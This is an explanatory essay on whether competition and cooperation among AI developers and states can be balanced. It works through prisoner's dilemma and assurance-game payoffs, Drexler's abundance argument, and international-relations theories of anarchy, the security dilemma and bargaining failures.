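# Competition and Cooperation in AI Development: Can They Be Balanced, or Must One Dominate?

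## What do competition and cooperation mean in AI development?

Competition in AI development is the rivalry among companies and states to build more capable AI and benefit from it first. Cooperation is any arrangement through which these rivals coordinate what they build, how fast they build it or what precautions they take. The two conflict because precautions slow development, so a developer that takes them may fall behind one that does not. Calls in 2026 to slow AI development made this a practical problem as well as a theoretical one.

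Most of the argument concerns frontier developers, the companies or state programmes that build AI at or near the highest capability yet reached. Much of their competition is ordinary business. It becomes a race when the reward for being first or staying ahead is large enough that rivals accept risks they would otherwise avoid. Politicians and journalists often call any close contest a race, whether or not anyone is taking extra risks to win it.

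### Who competes, and how closely

Frontier AI development in the United States is largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Gul (2026) in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. China has dozens of developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, ByteDance and the food-delivery company Meituan. Gul describes them as competing as fiercely with one another as with foreign rivals. So a deal between Washington and Beijing would not by itself end the competition, because companies within each country would still compete with one another.

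Companies compete for customers, partly on price. In October 2026, Moonshot launched its Kimi K3.1 Pro model at half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Companies also compete for computing power, the specialised chips and data centres on which models run. Moonshot unveiled an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July 2026 and stopped taking new subscribers three days later because demand had exceeded its capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford University figures in The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Companies compete for skilled staff too, and the same figures show an 89% drop in the migration of AI talent to the United States.

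States want economic growth and military strength from AI, and some officials fear that a rival could get far enough ahead to dominate everyone else. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) traces how this fear has shaped American policy. President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. AGI is roughly AI that matches capable humans at most or all mental work.

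It is less clear whether China is racing in the same sense. Rendall and colleagues think that it does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, before anyone else. Two of those colleagues, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, had gone further a year earlier in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They argued that there was no race to AGI, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, talent still moved between companies and countries, and many leading models were open-weight, so anyone could download and run them. The fall in migration to the United States weakens the point about talent. The point about open weights has held up better, since Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026.

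Rival AI developers are close in capability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared publicly available models on a common scale of test results. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a level an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. Using a different scale and older data, the research group Epoch AI had found that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

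Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap between their internal models could be larger or smaller than these figures. The gap also depends on the skill. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the older Kimi K3 scored 32.2% when British and American government institutes tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks, against an average of 76.2% for top American models. Still, a general lead of about three months is short enough to affect decisions, because a leader that stopped for that long would lose it if its pursuer kept up its pace.

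### Who could cooperate with whom

Companies could cooperate with one another, for instance by sharing safety techniques or agreeing on tests that every model must pass before release, and with governments by opening their models to inspection. Agreements between governments could go much further, because a state can compel its own companies to comply. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list several things that rival states might do together without limiting AI capabilities: research how to make AI safe, guard against severe misuse, prepare society for advanced AI, and develop ways to verify that each party is keeping an agreement.

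An agreement's success can depend on developers who haven't joined it. The three leading American companies could all keep a promise to one another, and it could still fail in its purpose if a Chinese developer three months behind them hadn't made the same promise. The American companies would know this when deciding whether to keep their word.

### Some terms from game theory

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* states in its definition that the outcome may be one that none of the parties intended, and the worry about AI is that its development will end this way.

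A situation is zero-sum if one party's gain is always another's equal loss. Two companies bidding for the same shipment of chips come close to this. AI development as a whole is not zero-sum, because a new medicine could benefit both sides and a disaster could ruin both. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. If two companies would each prefer to test their models for another month, provided the other also waits, a shared month of testing is a Pareto improvement. A purely zero-sum situation has no Pareto improvements, so rivals cannot both gain by negotiating.

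An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather be together. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, even though one friend would have preferred the other shop. An equilibrium is therefore stable but not necessarily good, and there may be more than one.

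### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide once whether to race or hold back, without seeing the other's decision. Holding back might mean stopping completely, testing for longer, or pacing, which means limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. The numbers stand for how much each developer values each result.

| | B holds back | B races |
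|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A by one point whatever B does, and B faces the same payoffs. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although both could have had 3. Joint restraint would be a Pareto improvement over joint racing, but it is not an equilibrium, since either developer could gain by racing while the other holds back.

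This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. Defecting means breaking, or declining to join, a cooperative arrangement for one's own advantage. Promises and better information about B would not help in this game, because A would gain a point by racing even if it were certain that B would keep its word.

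### The assurance game

The payoff for racing alone could be 2 instead of 4, perhaps because a rushed system may escape its developer's control, or because the rival can steal or copy it before the developer benefits from its lead.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| A races | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B races, A should still race, since 1 is better than 0. But if B holds back, A now does better by holding back too. This is an assurance game, also called a trust dilemma or stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to, and to defect if it does not. The name "stag hunt" comes from a story, which appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, about two hunters who can catch a stag only together. Each would rather share a stag than eat a hare alone, but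 a hunter who waits for the stag while the other goes after a hare gets nothing.

The assurance game has two equilibria, joint restraint and joint racing, and which one the players reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If *p* is the probability that B holds back, holding back is worth 3*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = *p* + 1. Holding back is therefore better for A when *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives 3*p* for holding back and 3*p* + 1 for racing, so racing is better for A however confident it is that B will hold back.

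Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that as joint restraint becomes more valuable relative to joint racing, a state needs less confidence that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. In their example, the payoffs are 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for joint racing and 0 for being left behind. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees a greater than one-in-nine chance that its rival will. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

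Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish verification, which provides information about what a party is doing, from enforcement, which changes the payoffs by penalizing defection. If a treaty imposed a penalty worth 2 on any developer that raced while the other held back, the lone racer's payoff in the tables would fall from 4 to 2, and the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game. Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma need some such penalty before a promise can work, while rivals already in an assurance game may need only trust and information.

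Joint racing is stable in the assurance game, as it is in the prisoner's dilemma. A developer can sincerely prefer joint restraint and still race if it thinks its rival sees the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. So each developer needs to know what the other is doing and have some idea of how the other weighs the risks.

### Which game is it?

People who disagree about AI policy often disagree about which payoff table applies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute a prisoner's dilemma to advocates of racing, then revise its payoffs in three steps. They first cut the payoff for joint racing from 2 to 1, arguing that a race raises the risk of catastrophe. The game remains a prisoner's dilemma because each side is still tempted to race alone. They next cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead may not bring domination. Racing and holding back then score the same when the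 rival holds back. Last, they raise the payoff for joint restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation, which produces an assurance game. They ask readers to focus on the order of the payoffs rather than the exact figures. An advocate of racing could reject the second and third steps without a logical error, because both rest on judgements about what advanced AI will do.

Different parts of AI development may also be different games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. If this is roughly right, two companies could find it easier to agree on a safety test than on a limit to how fast they develop new capabilities.

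Both tables simplify by giving A and B identical payoffs, but a leader and a pursuer may want different things. Roussel and colleagues find conditions under which the leader prefers to pause while the pursuer prefers to race. The tables also include only two players, a simplification that Roussel and colleagues defend on the grounds that few countries have the necessary computing infrastructure and talent. That defence is reasonable for states but weaker for companies, given the dozens of Chinese developers that Gul describes.

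### What "dominate" and "balance" mean

Competition and cooperation already coexist in a weak sense, since companies that compete for customers also exchange safety research. It is harder to say what happens when the two conflict.

Competition dominates if developers abandon restraint whenever it would mean losing an advantage. They might still sign joint statements and run safety tests, but a company would skip or shorten a test when a rival was about to release a better model.

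Cooperation dominates if a joint authority decides what gets built. Companies might still operate under their own names, but they would no longer choose how capable their systems should be or when to build them.

Competition and cooperation are in balance if rivals compete within limits that they keep to even when they would gain by breaking them. The limits could be light, such as compulsory safety testing with no cap on capability, or severe. Even a ban on superintelligence would count as balance if developers remained free to outdo one another at everything short of it. A limit that nobody has yet had a reason to break provides little evidence of whether developers would keep to it. The leading AI companies could have such a reason fairly often, because a lead of about three months is at stake.

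## Could abundance give rivals shared goals?

Whether rivals race or hold back depends on what each expects to gain, and advanced AI could change that by creating far more wealth. Eric Drexler, an engineer who pioneered the idea of molecular nanotechnology, argues that a large enough increase would give rivals much the same goal. Each would care more about making sure the new wealth arrives than about getting the biggest share of it. He made the argument in a 2018 talk in London and again in the article *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024).

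A "Paretotopian" outcome (from "Pareto" and "utopia") leaves almost everyone better off than today and almost no one worse off. Drexler thinks AI could make such outcomes achievable by automating research and development, including AI development, and then production.

### Dividing a larger total

Drexler starts with a zero-sum situation in which two actors, A and B, divide a fixed stock of resources. Let the stock be 1, with 0.5 for each.

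Suppose the stock grows by half, to 1.5. Equal shares are now 0.75, so both can gain. But A could get 1.35 by taking 90%, which would leave B with 0.15, less than a third of what B had at the start. Each side could gain a lot by being greedy and has good reason to fear that the other will be.

If the stock grows a thousandfold instead, equal shares are 500 each. A could still take 90%, but B would have 100, which is 200 times what B started with. Even a very unequal division would make both richer.

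A's own gain from greed also looks smaller. Drexler assumes that extra wealth matters less to those who already have a lot. He represents this with a logarithm, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. A's move from 0.5 to 500 is then worth almost 12 times as much as the move from 500 to 900.

Finally, Drexler warned in 2018 that "greed brings risk". If A tries to take nearly everything, others will resist, and A could lose its gains or start a war that ruins both sides. A does better to aim for a division the others consider reasonably fair. They also have less reason to fight over what counts as fair, because many different divisions would leave everyone far richer. He predicted that fighting over resources in the South China Sea would look absurd to people who expected such wealth.

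MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), of Forethought, make a similar argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They argue that a small fraction of an enormous total could be more than a competitor should expect to get by trying to win, but add that nothing guarantees people will share the abundance.

However, a shared desire for abundance may not lead rivals to favor caution. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) points out that people alive today have reason to want superintelligence soon enough to benefit from it, especially if it could greatly extend their lives. Two leaders who agreed that AI would enrich everyone might therefore agree to develop it quickly.

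### How much risk would a rival accept?

Drexler does not calculate how strong the temptation to take more would be. The worked example below uses his assumptions, but the calculations are not his.

A and B again start with 0.5 each, and the total grows to *T*. A can settle for half or try for 90%. If the attempt fails, A falls back to 0.5. Let *r* be the chance of failure and *u*(*x*) the value to A of having *x*. A is indifferent between the two options when

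(1 − *r*) × *u*(0.9*T*) + *r* × *u*(0.5) = *u*(0.5*T*).

If A values wealth by its logarithm, the solution is *r* = ln 1.8 / ln(1.8*T*). The table gives the highest risk of failure that A would accept under this and two other assumptions.

| How A values more wealth | Total grows by half | Total grows a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Every extra unit is worth the same (linear) | 71% | 44% |
| Every doubling is worth the same (logarithmic) | 59% | 8% |
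| Every doubling is worth half as much as the one before | 47% | 0.04% |

If value rises linearly with wealth, the risk A would accept never falls below 44%, however much wealth AI creates, because 90% of the total is always 1.8 times as much as 50% of it. If value rises logarithmically, A accepts much less risk as wealth grows. So Drexler's argument depends heavily on how fast the value of additional wealth declines.

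Another problem with the logarithm, which Drexler acknowledges in a footnote, is that going from 500 to 900 is worth exactly as much as going from 0.5 to 0.9. The reward for greed has not shrunk, and A is more careful only because it has more to lose. Drexler thinks real people would feel differently. Someone who lives on $100,000 a year would be far keener to double that than to get $200 million a year instead of $100 million. The bottom row of the table is one way to represent this feeling, and it makes his case much stronger. But this is how someone feels when looking ahead from $100,000, and a person who already had $100 million a year might want the second hundred million quite badly.

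Drexler's argument therefore works only if rivals face one large decision instead of a series of small ones. Seventeen rounds of 50% growth would multiply the total almost a thousandfold, but if A valued wealth by its logarithm and took the rounds one at a time, risking only the latest round's growth, it would accept a 59% risk in every round. At 3.5% a year, which Drexler gives as the usual growth rate of the world economy, a 50% increase takes about 12 years and a thousandfold increase about 200. AI would have to shorten those 200 years enough for today's leaders to plan around a thousandfold increase, and the leaders would have to believe beforehand that it would.

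The increase might also be much smaller. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century's worth of technological progress to more than double average incomes, and they think AI and robot labour could raise incomes much further. With logarithmic value, A would accept a 46% risk if the total only doubled and a 20% risk if it grew tenfold.

The risk A would accept also depends on how much it would lose by failing. Suppose a failed attempt starts a war that leaves A with a hundredth of its original wealth. With logarithmic value, A would then accept a risk of about 10% if the total grew by half and about 5% if it grew a thousandfold. Most of A's caution would come from fear of the war, which it would have even without abundance.

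Even an 8% limit would not stop a state that was 95% sure of winning. But Drexler argues in *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025) that no state could justify such confidence. A rival may have made hidden advances or stolen secrets, and nobody knows how a war between AI-equipped militaries would go. He cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that went undetected in critical American infrastructure for years until 2023. He adds that if one side did become sure of winning, the other might turn to nuclear weapons.

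This uncertainty gives leaders a good reason to be cautious, but they may not be. Rendall and colleagues warn that because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, two states could each overestimate their own strength and go to war expecting to win.

### Goods that growth may not supply

People can get enough of some goods, such as food. Other goods, such as software and medical knowledge, are non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. Drexler expects both kinds of good to reduce conflict, since a party has little reason to fight over something it already has enough of or can copy.

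Status is different, because one person can rise in rank only if another falls. Drexler argued in 2018 that growth could end poverty without changing anyone's rank, with billionaires building starships while the world's poorest people had only orbital spacecraft. That might satisfy people who want to keep their position, but it offers nothing to a rival who wants to overtake them. Market share has the same limit, because companies cannot all increase theirs at once, however large the market becomes.

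*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* (2026), a critical survey of such proposals, treats the whole argument as dependent on states caring about absolute gains. States may instead care about relative gains, meaning what they gain compared with a rival, because a richer rival can buy more weapons.

Other goods are hard to divide. If two groups claim the same holy site, a thousandfold increase in wealth does not produce a second one. The survey mentions a lottery as the standard solution but notes that nobody has worked out how to set up and enforce one. Drexler similarly concedes in a footnote to *Coercive Cooperation* (2025) that his figures may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary, reclaiming sacred national soil, etc."

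He also sees the desire for power over others as a remaining problem and ties it to security. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he writes that abundance addresses rivals' motives but not their safety. A neighbour's wealth does not harm a state unless the neighbour uses it against that state, but the state cannot be sure this will never happen.

Whether AI can bring abundance is also disputed. Rendall and colleagues accept that scarcity might largely disappear as a source of conflict, but they cite the philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal, who argues that AI cannot end scarcity.

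### From arms racing to joint defence

Drexler's later articles address the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to become safer make another less safe, so both arm. In *Coercive Cooperation*, he has two great powers each choose between joint defence and domination, with these payoffs.

| | B seeks joint defence | B seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| A seeks joint defence | A gets 95, B gets 95 | A gets −100, B gets 100 |
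| A seeks domination | A gets 100, B gets −100 | Each gets 100 or −100, with deep uncertainty |

Drexler says that informed and rational states would choose joint defence if they trusted each other. His figures do not quite support this, because taken literally they form a prisoner's dilemma, in which A does better by seeking domination whatever B does. If B seeks joint defence, A gets 100 by seeking domination and only 95 by cooperating. If B seeks domination, A has a chance of winning by doing the same but is certain to lose by cooperating.

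If A's attempt to dominate a cooperative rival had more than a 2.5% chance of failing and leaving A with −100, A would prefer to cooperate. The prisoner's dilemma would then become an assurance game.

Trust would still be a serious problem. If such a bid fails one time in ten, and each side has an even chance when both seek domination, A should cooperate only if it is more than 87% confident that B will too. In the example from *The Manhattan Trap*, a state needed only a one-in-nine chance that its rival would cooperate, because being left behind was just slightly worse than joint racing. In Drexler's table, a state that cooperates alone suffers a catastrophe. Abundance makes cheating less tempting in his model, but it does little to reassure a state that might be cheated.

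That is why Drexler emphasizes defence and verification so heavily. He expects AI to make it possible to design and build enough defensive systems that attacking would be pointless. States could check one another through what he calls structured transparency, revealing particular facts while protecting other secrets. For instance, software might redact documents automatically or limit which questions an inspector could ask. These measures would lower the chance that a rival could cheat undetected and reduce the harm it could do by cheating.

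Drexler thinks governments reject joint defence mainly because they believe it is technically impossible. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024) describes a late pivot that does not require them to stop competing now. Analysts and participants in unofficial talks between rivals prepare plans while the arms race continues. As the dangers grow, governments adopt the plans and turn their arms industries towards defence. The first state to see the advantages could press the other to join. Drexler prefers warnings about where the race is heading to threats of punishment, because warnings are more credible and less provocative.

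The plan has a timing problem. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler expects secure software to come first, then tools for transparency, then enormous productive capacity, and large-scale defensive systems last. States could therefore have the factories to build new weapons before they have the defences that would make those weapons useless. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* warns of a "last scramble" for position in this period. A state that expected a settlement to protect everyone's holdings would have a reason to seize what it could beforehand.

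### When rivals run out of things to agree on

Drexler's argument is mostly about how much each party gets, but parties may also disagree about what the wealth is for. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss this problem in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025).

People with very different values agree today that health, wealth and personal freedom are good. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this agreement will last, because these goods are useful for almost any purpose. They compare the view that only pleasant experience makes a life go well with the view that a life goes well when people get what they want. Supporters of either view would cure diseases today. With far more advanced technology, supporters of the first view might aim for undifferentiated bliss in which people want hardly anything, which supporters of the second might think a poor sort of life.

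The two could cooperate for a long time before their priorities diverged. Each might start by tackling easily curable diseases and then extreme poverty. Eventually, the best future for one could rule out the best future for the other. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this point could be very far from today's world.

They also think current agreement partly reflects social pressure. For example, the Mormon Church prohibited polygamy, one of its defining practices, in 1890 after intense pressure from the American government. Most Mormons now disapprove of it. A group that no longer needed its neighbours' trade or goodwill would have less reason to adapt.

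Wealth could also change which desires people spend on. People tend to satisfy their cheapest desires first, then spend more on those that extra resources keep helping to satisfy. Those could be altruistic, but MacAskill and Moorhouse note that someone might want ever more galaxies as collector's items, or more giant works of art than a rival has. They estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what that wealth would earn at a 5% return. They call this weak evidence that greater wealth alone will not make people give away a larger share.

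The same tendency could undermine Drexler's argument, which depends on the assumption that additional wealth is worth less to people as they get richer. If very rich parties turn to desires that are never satisfied, their preferences move closer to the linear row of the table above, in which A would accept a 44% risk even after thousandfold growth.

MacAskill and Moorhouse infer that the timing of a bargain matters. People negotiating now might be content with ordinary goods they value highly, but they would be much harder to satisfy once they were rich. Drexler's argument also supports bargaining early, because it relies on how the future looks from today. Rivals may find it easiest to agree on how to divide the new wealth before any of them has it.

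### Trade between parties with different goals

Parties do not need the same values to gain from a deal. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world is better for it. On a much larger scale, people with conventional ideas of a good life could have the Milky Way, while a group that wants as much total happiness as possible could have the other galaxies within reach. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted.

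Such deals work best when the parties want different things, such as different places or natural resources, or when one party is in more of a hurry than the other. They can also work when the same resources can serve both parties' goals. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom could create a society that has plenty of both.

Parties with similar goals can find it harder to trade. Two people who think worship is the most important thing in life, but who worship different gods, have little to offer each other. Either could make a better bargain with someone who mainly cares about the environment. Rival AI developers may likewise have less to trade, and more to fight over, if each wants its own system to be the one that shapes the future.

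MacAskill and Moorhouse think superintelligence could make contracts iron-clad. This might solve commitment problems, in which a deal that both sides want fails because one cannot credibly promise to keep it. But trade also depends on power staying spread among many parties, because a few people who controlled everything would have little need to bargain with anyone else.

Threats could spoil even a well-organised system of trade. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice could threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. The animals may suffer if he refuses, and he loses resources he would have used well if he gives in. Either way, he would probably have preferred a world without Alice.

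MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even a few threats, if carried out, could destroy much of the future's value, because some harms take few resources to cause and many moral views give harms more weight than benefits. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of what they own to people who do. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they have not studied threats in depth, and they doubt that all parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them. Abundance offers no obvious protection, since it would give the party making a threat more resources to carry it out and the target more to lose.

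### Is human welfare a goal or a means?

Leaders of AI companies often describe success as cured diseases, clean energy and better education. Hardly anyone objects to these goals, but as *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* points out, they leave open who will hold power and how people will govern themselves afterwards.

Rivals share the goal of broad human welfare only if each would pursue it even when it served no other purpose. Many people would, but it is harder to tell whether governments and companies would, because promoting welfare has often served their other goals. A government that wanted only military strength would still need healthy, educated workers, and a company that wanted only profit would still need customers who could pay.

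Advanced AI could remove some of these reasons. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect human labour to have no economic value in a world with AGI. A government that had valued its citizens' health only because it needed their work could then neglect them without becoming weaker. Before AGI, it might have spent as much on hospitals as a government that cared about its people for their own sake, so a rival could not safely use that spending to predict what either government would do later.

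Rivals can still work together as long as welfare is useful to all of them, but their common interest in avoiding disaster is more durable. Extinction would defeat nearly every aim a state or company could have. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* observes that people agree more easily on what counts as disaster than on what counts as flourishing. Two governments could therefore agree on precautions against losing control of AI without first settling what their new wealth is for.

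## Why do some hold that competition is inevitable?

Some scholars of international relations argue that rival states can end up racing even when they want the same things, because no authority can make them keep a bargain. Another argument is that whoever competes hardest tends to survive and spread, whatever most people would prefer. Others think technology develops along a path nobody can do much to change. These arguments overlap in places, but each could fail while the others held, so they need separate answers.

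### No authority stands above states

A court can make a company pay for breaking a contract, but no court can do this to a great power. Political scientists use the word "anarchy" to mean this lack of a common government, not disorder. In 1959, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz famously described its consequences: "war occurs because there is nothing to prevent it" (quoted in Fearon, 1995, *Rationalist Explanations for War*).

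Waltz later argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that insecure states must think about relative gains, even when a deal would profit both sides. Joseph Grieco turned this idea into a formula in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988). If a deal brings a state a gain of *V* and brings its partner *W*, the deal's worth to the state is

*V* − *k*(*W* − *V*),

where *k* measures how much the state minds its partner gaining more.

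Suppose a joint AI project would bring state A a gain of 10 and state B a gain of 20, and A values the project at its own gain minus *k* times the gap between the two. The project is worth 10 − 10*k* to A, so A refuses if *k* is above 1. If AI multiplied both gains by a thousand, the project would be worth 10,000 − 10,000*k*, and A would still refuse for the same values of *k*. The abundance Drexler describes therefore gives such a state no new reason to cooperate unless it also makes the state less worried about its rival. An equal split would solve the problem because it would leave no gap.

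In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), John Mearsheimer argues that great powers can never be sure what others intend or how much power would keep them safe, so they try to get as far ahead of their rivals as they can. Such a state would not settle for an equal share of power if it saw a chance to gain more.

### The security dilemma

States that want only to be safe can still frighten each other into arming, a problem known as the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet that could protect its shipping, but any fleet strong enough for that could also cut off other countries' trade and raid their coasts. When Germany built a powerful fleet, the British feared invasion. Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* describes how such reactions can intensify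 one another, even between states with compatible goals.

Jervis argues that the security dilemma eases when defending is easier than attacking, because a state can then make itself much safer while making its neighbours only slightly less safe. It also eases when states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, because a state can then protect itself without alarming anyone. He combines these two conditions into four possible worlds.

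| | Attacking is easier | Defending is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals cannot tell defence from offence** | Most dangerous: states that want only safety behave like aggressors | A security dilemma remains, but states can often all be reasonably safe |
| **Rivals can tell defence from offence** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible and states must watch for it | Most stable |

AI seems to belong in the top row. A model that finds flaws in software can help repair or exploit them, and a data centre looks much the same from outside either way. It is much less clear whether AI makes attacking or defending easier.

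Leaders' beliefs about the value of a small lead in AI may matter more than its actual value. Jervis points out that before 1914 most European leaders expected attackers to win quickly and with few losses. Trenches and machine guns proved them wrong, but only after they had planned, armed and mobilised on that expectation. Leaders who believe that a small lead in AI would bring victory may behave in the same way.

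Competitors will also ask how bad it would be to come second. In the American debate over whether to rush to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the United States had enough of a safety margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe. Jervis uses the debate to show that a state can wait to see what its rival does if it could survive being cheated, but otherwise has to act on suspicion.

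### Why rivals fight when a deal would serve both

Fearon thinks none of this fully explains war, because fighting is costly and so there should always be some settlement both sides prefer to it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* imagines a state, Strongland, with an 80% chance of beating its rival, Weakville. Suppose war would cost each side a tenth of the value of what they are fighting over. Strongland can then expect 70% of that value from a war and Weakville 10%, so both would do better with any agreement that gave Strongland between 70% and 90%.

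Fearon gives two main reasons why rational states might still fail to agree. The first is that each has private information about its own strength and a motive to misrepresent it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan could not correct the mistake by announcing how good its army was, since Russia would have had no reason to believe it. Explaining its plan of attack would have spoiled the plan. A state with a secret lead in AI would have a similar difficulty, because proving the lead could help its rival catch up.

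The second reason is a commitment problem. A simplified version of Fearon's model shows that this problem can arise even if both sides know everything about each other.

Suppose A and B have wealth of 100 to divide this year and another 100 next year. B is stronger today and would have a 70% chance of winning a war. But A is about to make a breakthrough in AI that would cut B's chance to 10%. The winner of a war gets everything from then on, and fighting costs each side 20.

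- If B attacks now, it can expect 70% of 200, minus 20, which is 120.
- If B waits, it will be too weak next year to gain anything by fighting. A can then keep the whole of next year's 100.
- The most that A can offer B for waiting is therefore all of this year's 100, and B prefers 120.

Yet both would be better off if B got 65 each year. B would have 130 instead of 120, and A would have 70 instead of the 40 it could expect from war. The deal fails because B knows that A, once stronger, would have no reason to hand over the second 65.

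If AI makes everyone a thousand times richer and war destroys a thousand times as much, B still attacks, because it expects 120,000 from war and 100,000 from peace. A state that cared less about extra wealth as it grew richer might prefer the certain 100,000 to a gamble, but a much stronger A could later take that too. Drexler's argument suggests that A would have less to gain from coercing B, but B's safety would then depend on A continuing to think so.

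Fearon's own model has an endless series of periods. A's chance of winning rises from *p*₁ to *p*₂ after the first, *c* is what war costs B, and *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, is how much weight the states give to each period compared with the one before. B attacks if

*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)².

A larger shift in power or greater patience makes war more likely, while a larger cost makes it less likely. Patience matters because B would bear the cost of war once but live with its weakness indefinitely. At a *δ* of 0.9, the formula multiplies that cost by just 0.01. Leaders who care more about the long term may therefore be more willing to fight.

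Fearon says that the declining state in this model "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger. It isn't afraid of being attacked later. He finds some of this fear in the German leaders of 1914, who thought a stronger Russia would be able to do as it liked in the Balkans. Russia could have promised to hold back, but everyone would have known that nobody could enforce the promise.

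Concessions can create the same problem when they are a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. A state might refuse to give up advanced chips for the same reason. Fearon also allows that some goods may be impossible to divide, but Powell (2006) argues that these are commitment problems too. For instance, a lottery for a disputed holy site would work if each group could trust the other to accept losing.

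A large advantage from striking first can make a peaceful settlement impossible. Suppose two sides, A and B, would each have a 70% chance of winning if they attacked first, and each would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the stakes by fighting. Each could then expect to gain 60% of the stakes by attacking. A settlement would have to give both sides at least that much to keep the peace, but their shares can't add up to more than 100%.

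### When states can cooperate without a world government

These arguments show how anarchy can cause conflict, but anarchy is always present, so it cannot explain why conflict occurs only sometimes. Fearon accepts this point. Several scholars have tried to identify what else determines whether bargains succeed or fail.

Duncan Snidal, in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), argues that relative gains matter most when there are only two states. Suppose three equal states, A, B and C, can make deals in pairs, and each deal brings both partners 10. If A refuses to deal with B because it fears B's gain, B can deal with C instead, and A falls behind both. So a state may want to cooperate because it cares about relative gains. This argument is fairly weak for the United States and China, which have no other equal to deal with, but stronger for companies, which have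 several rivals close behind them.

In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), Robert Powell asks why a state would care about relative gains. The states in his model want only their own wealth. They worry about a partner's larger gain when the partner could use it to attack them successfully and at little cost. When war is costly enough, they cooperate even if one gains more than the other. Grieco's *k*, a state's sensitivity to gaps in gains, therefore depends on circumstances and isn't fixed by anarchy.

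Glaser's *Realists as Optimists: Cooperation as Self-Help* (1994–95) starts from the same assumptions as Waltz but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Glaser agrees that states under anarchy must look after themselves, but argues that competing is not always the safest way to do it. A state that arms may lose the race, or may frighten its rival into becoming more dangerous, while restraint can show the rival that the state has no plans to attack. The argument is strongest when defence is easy and looks different from offence, but in AI the two are hard to tell apart.

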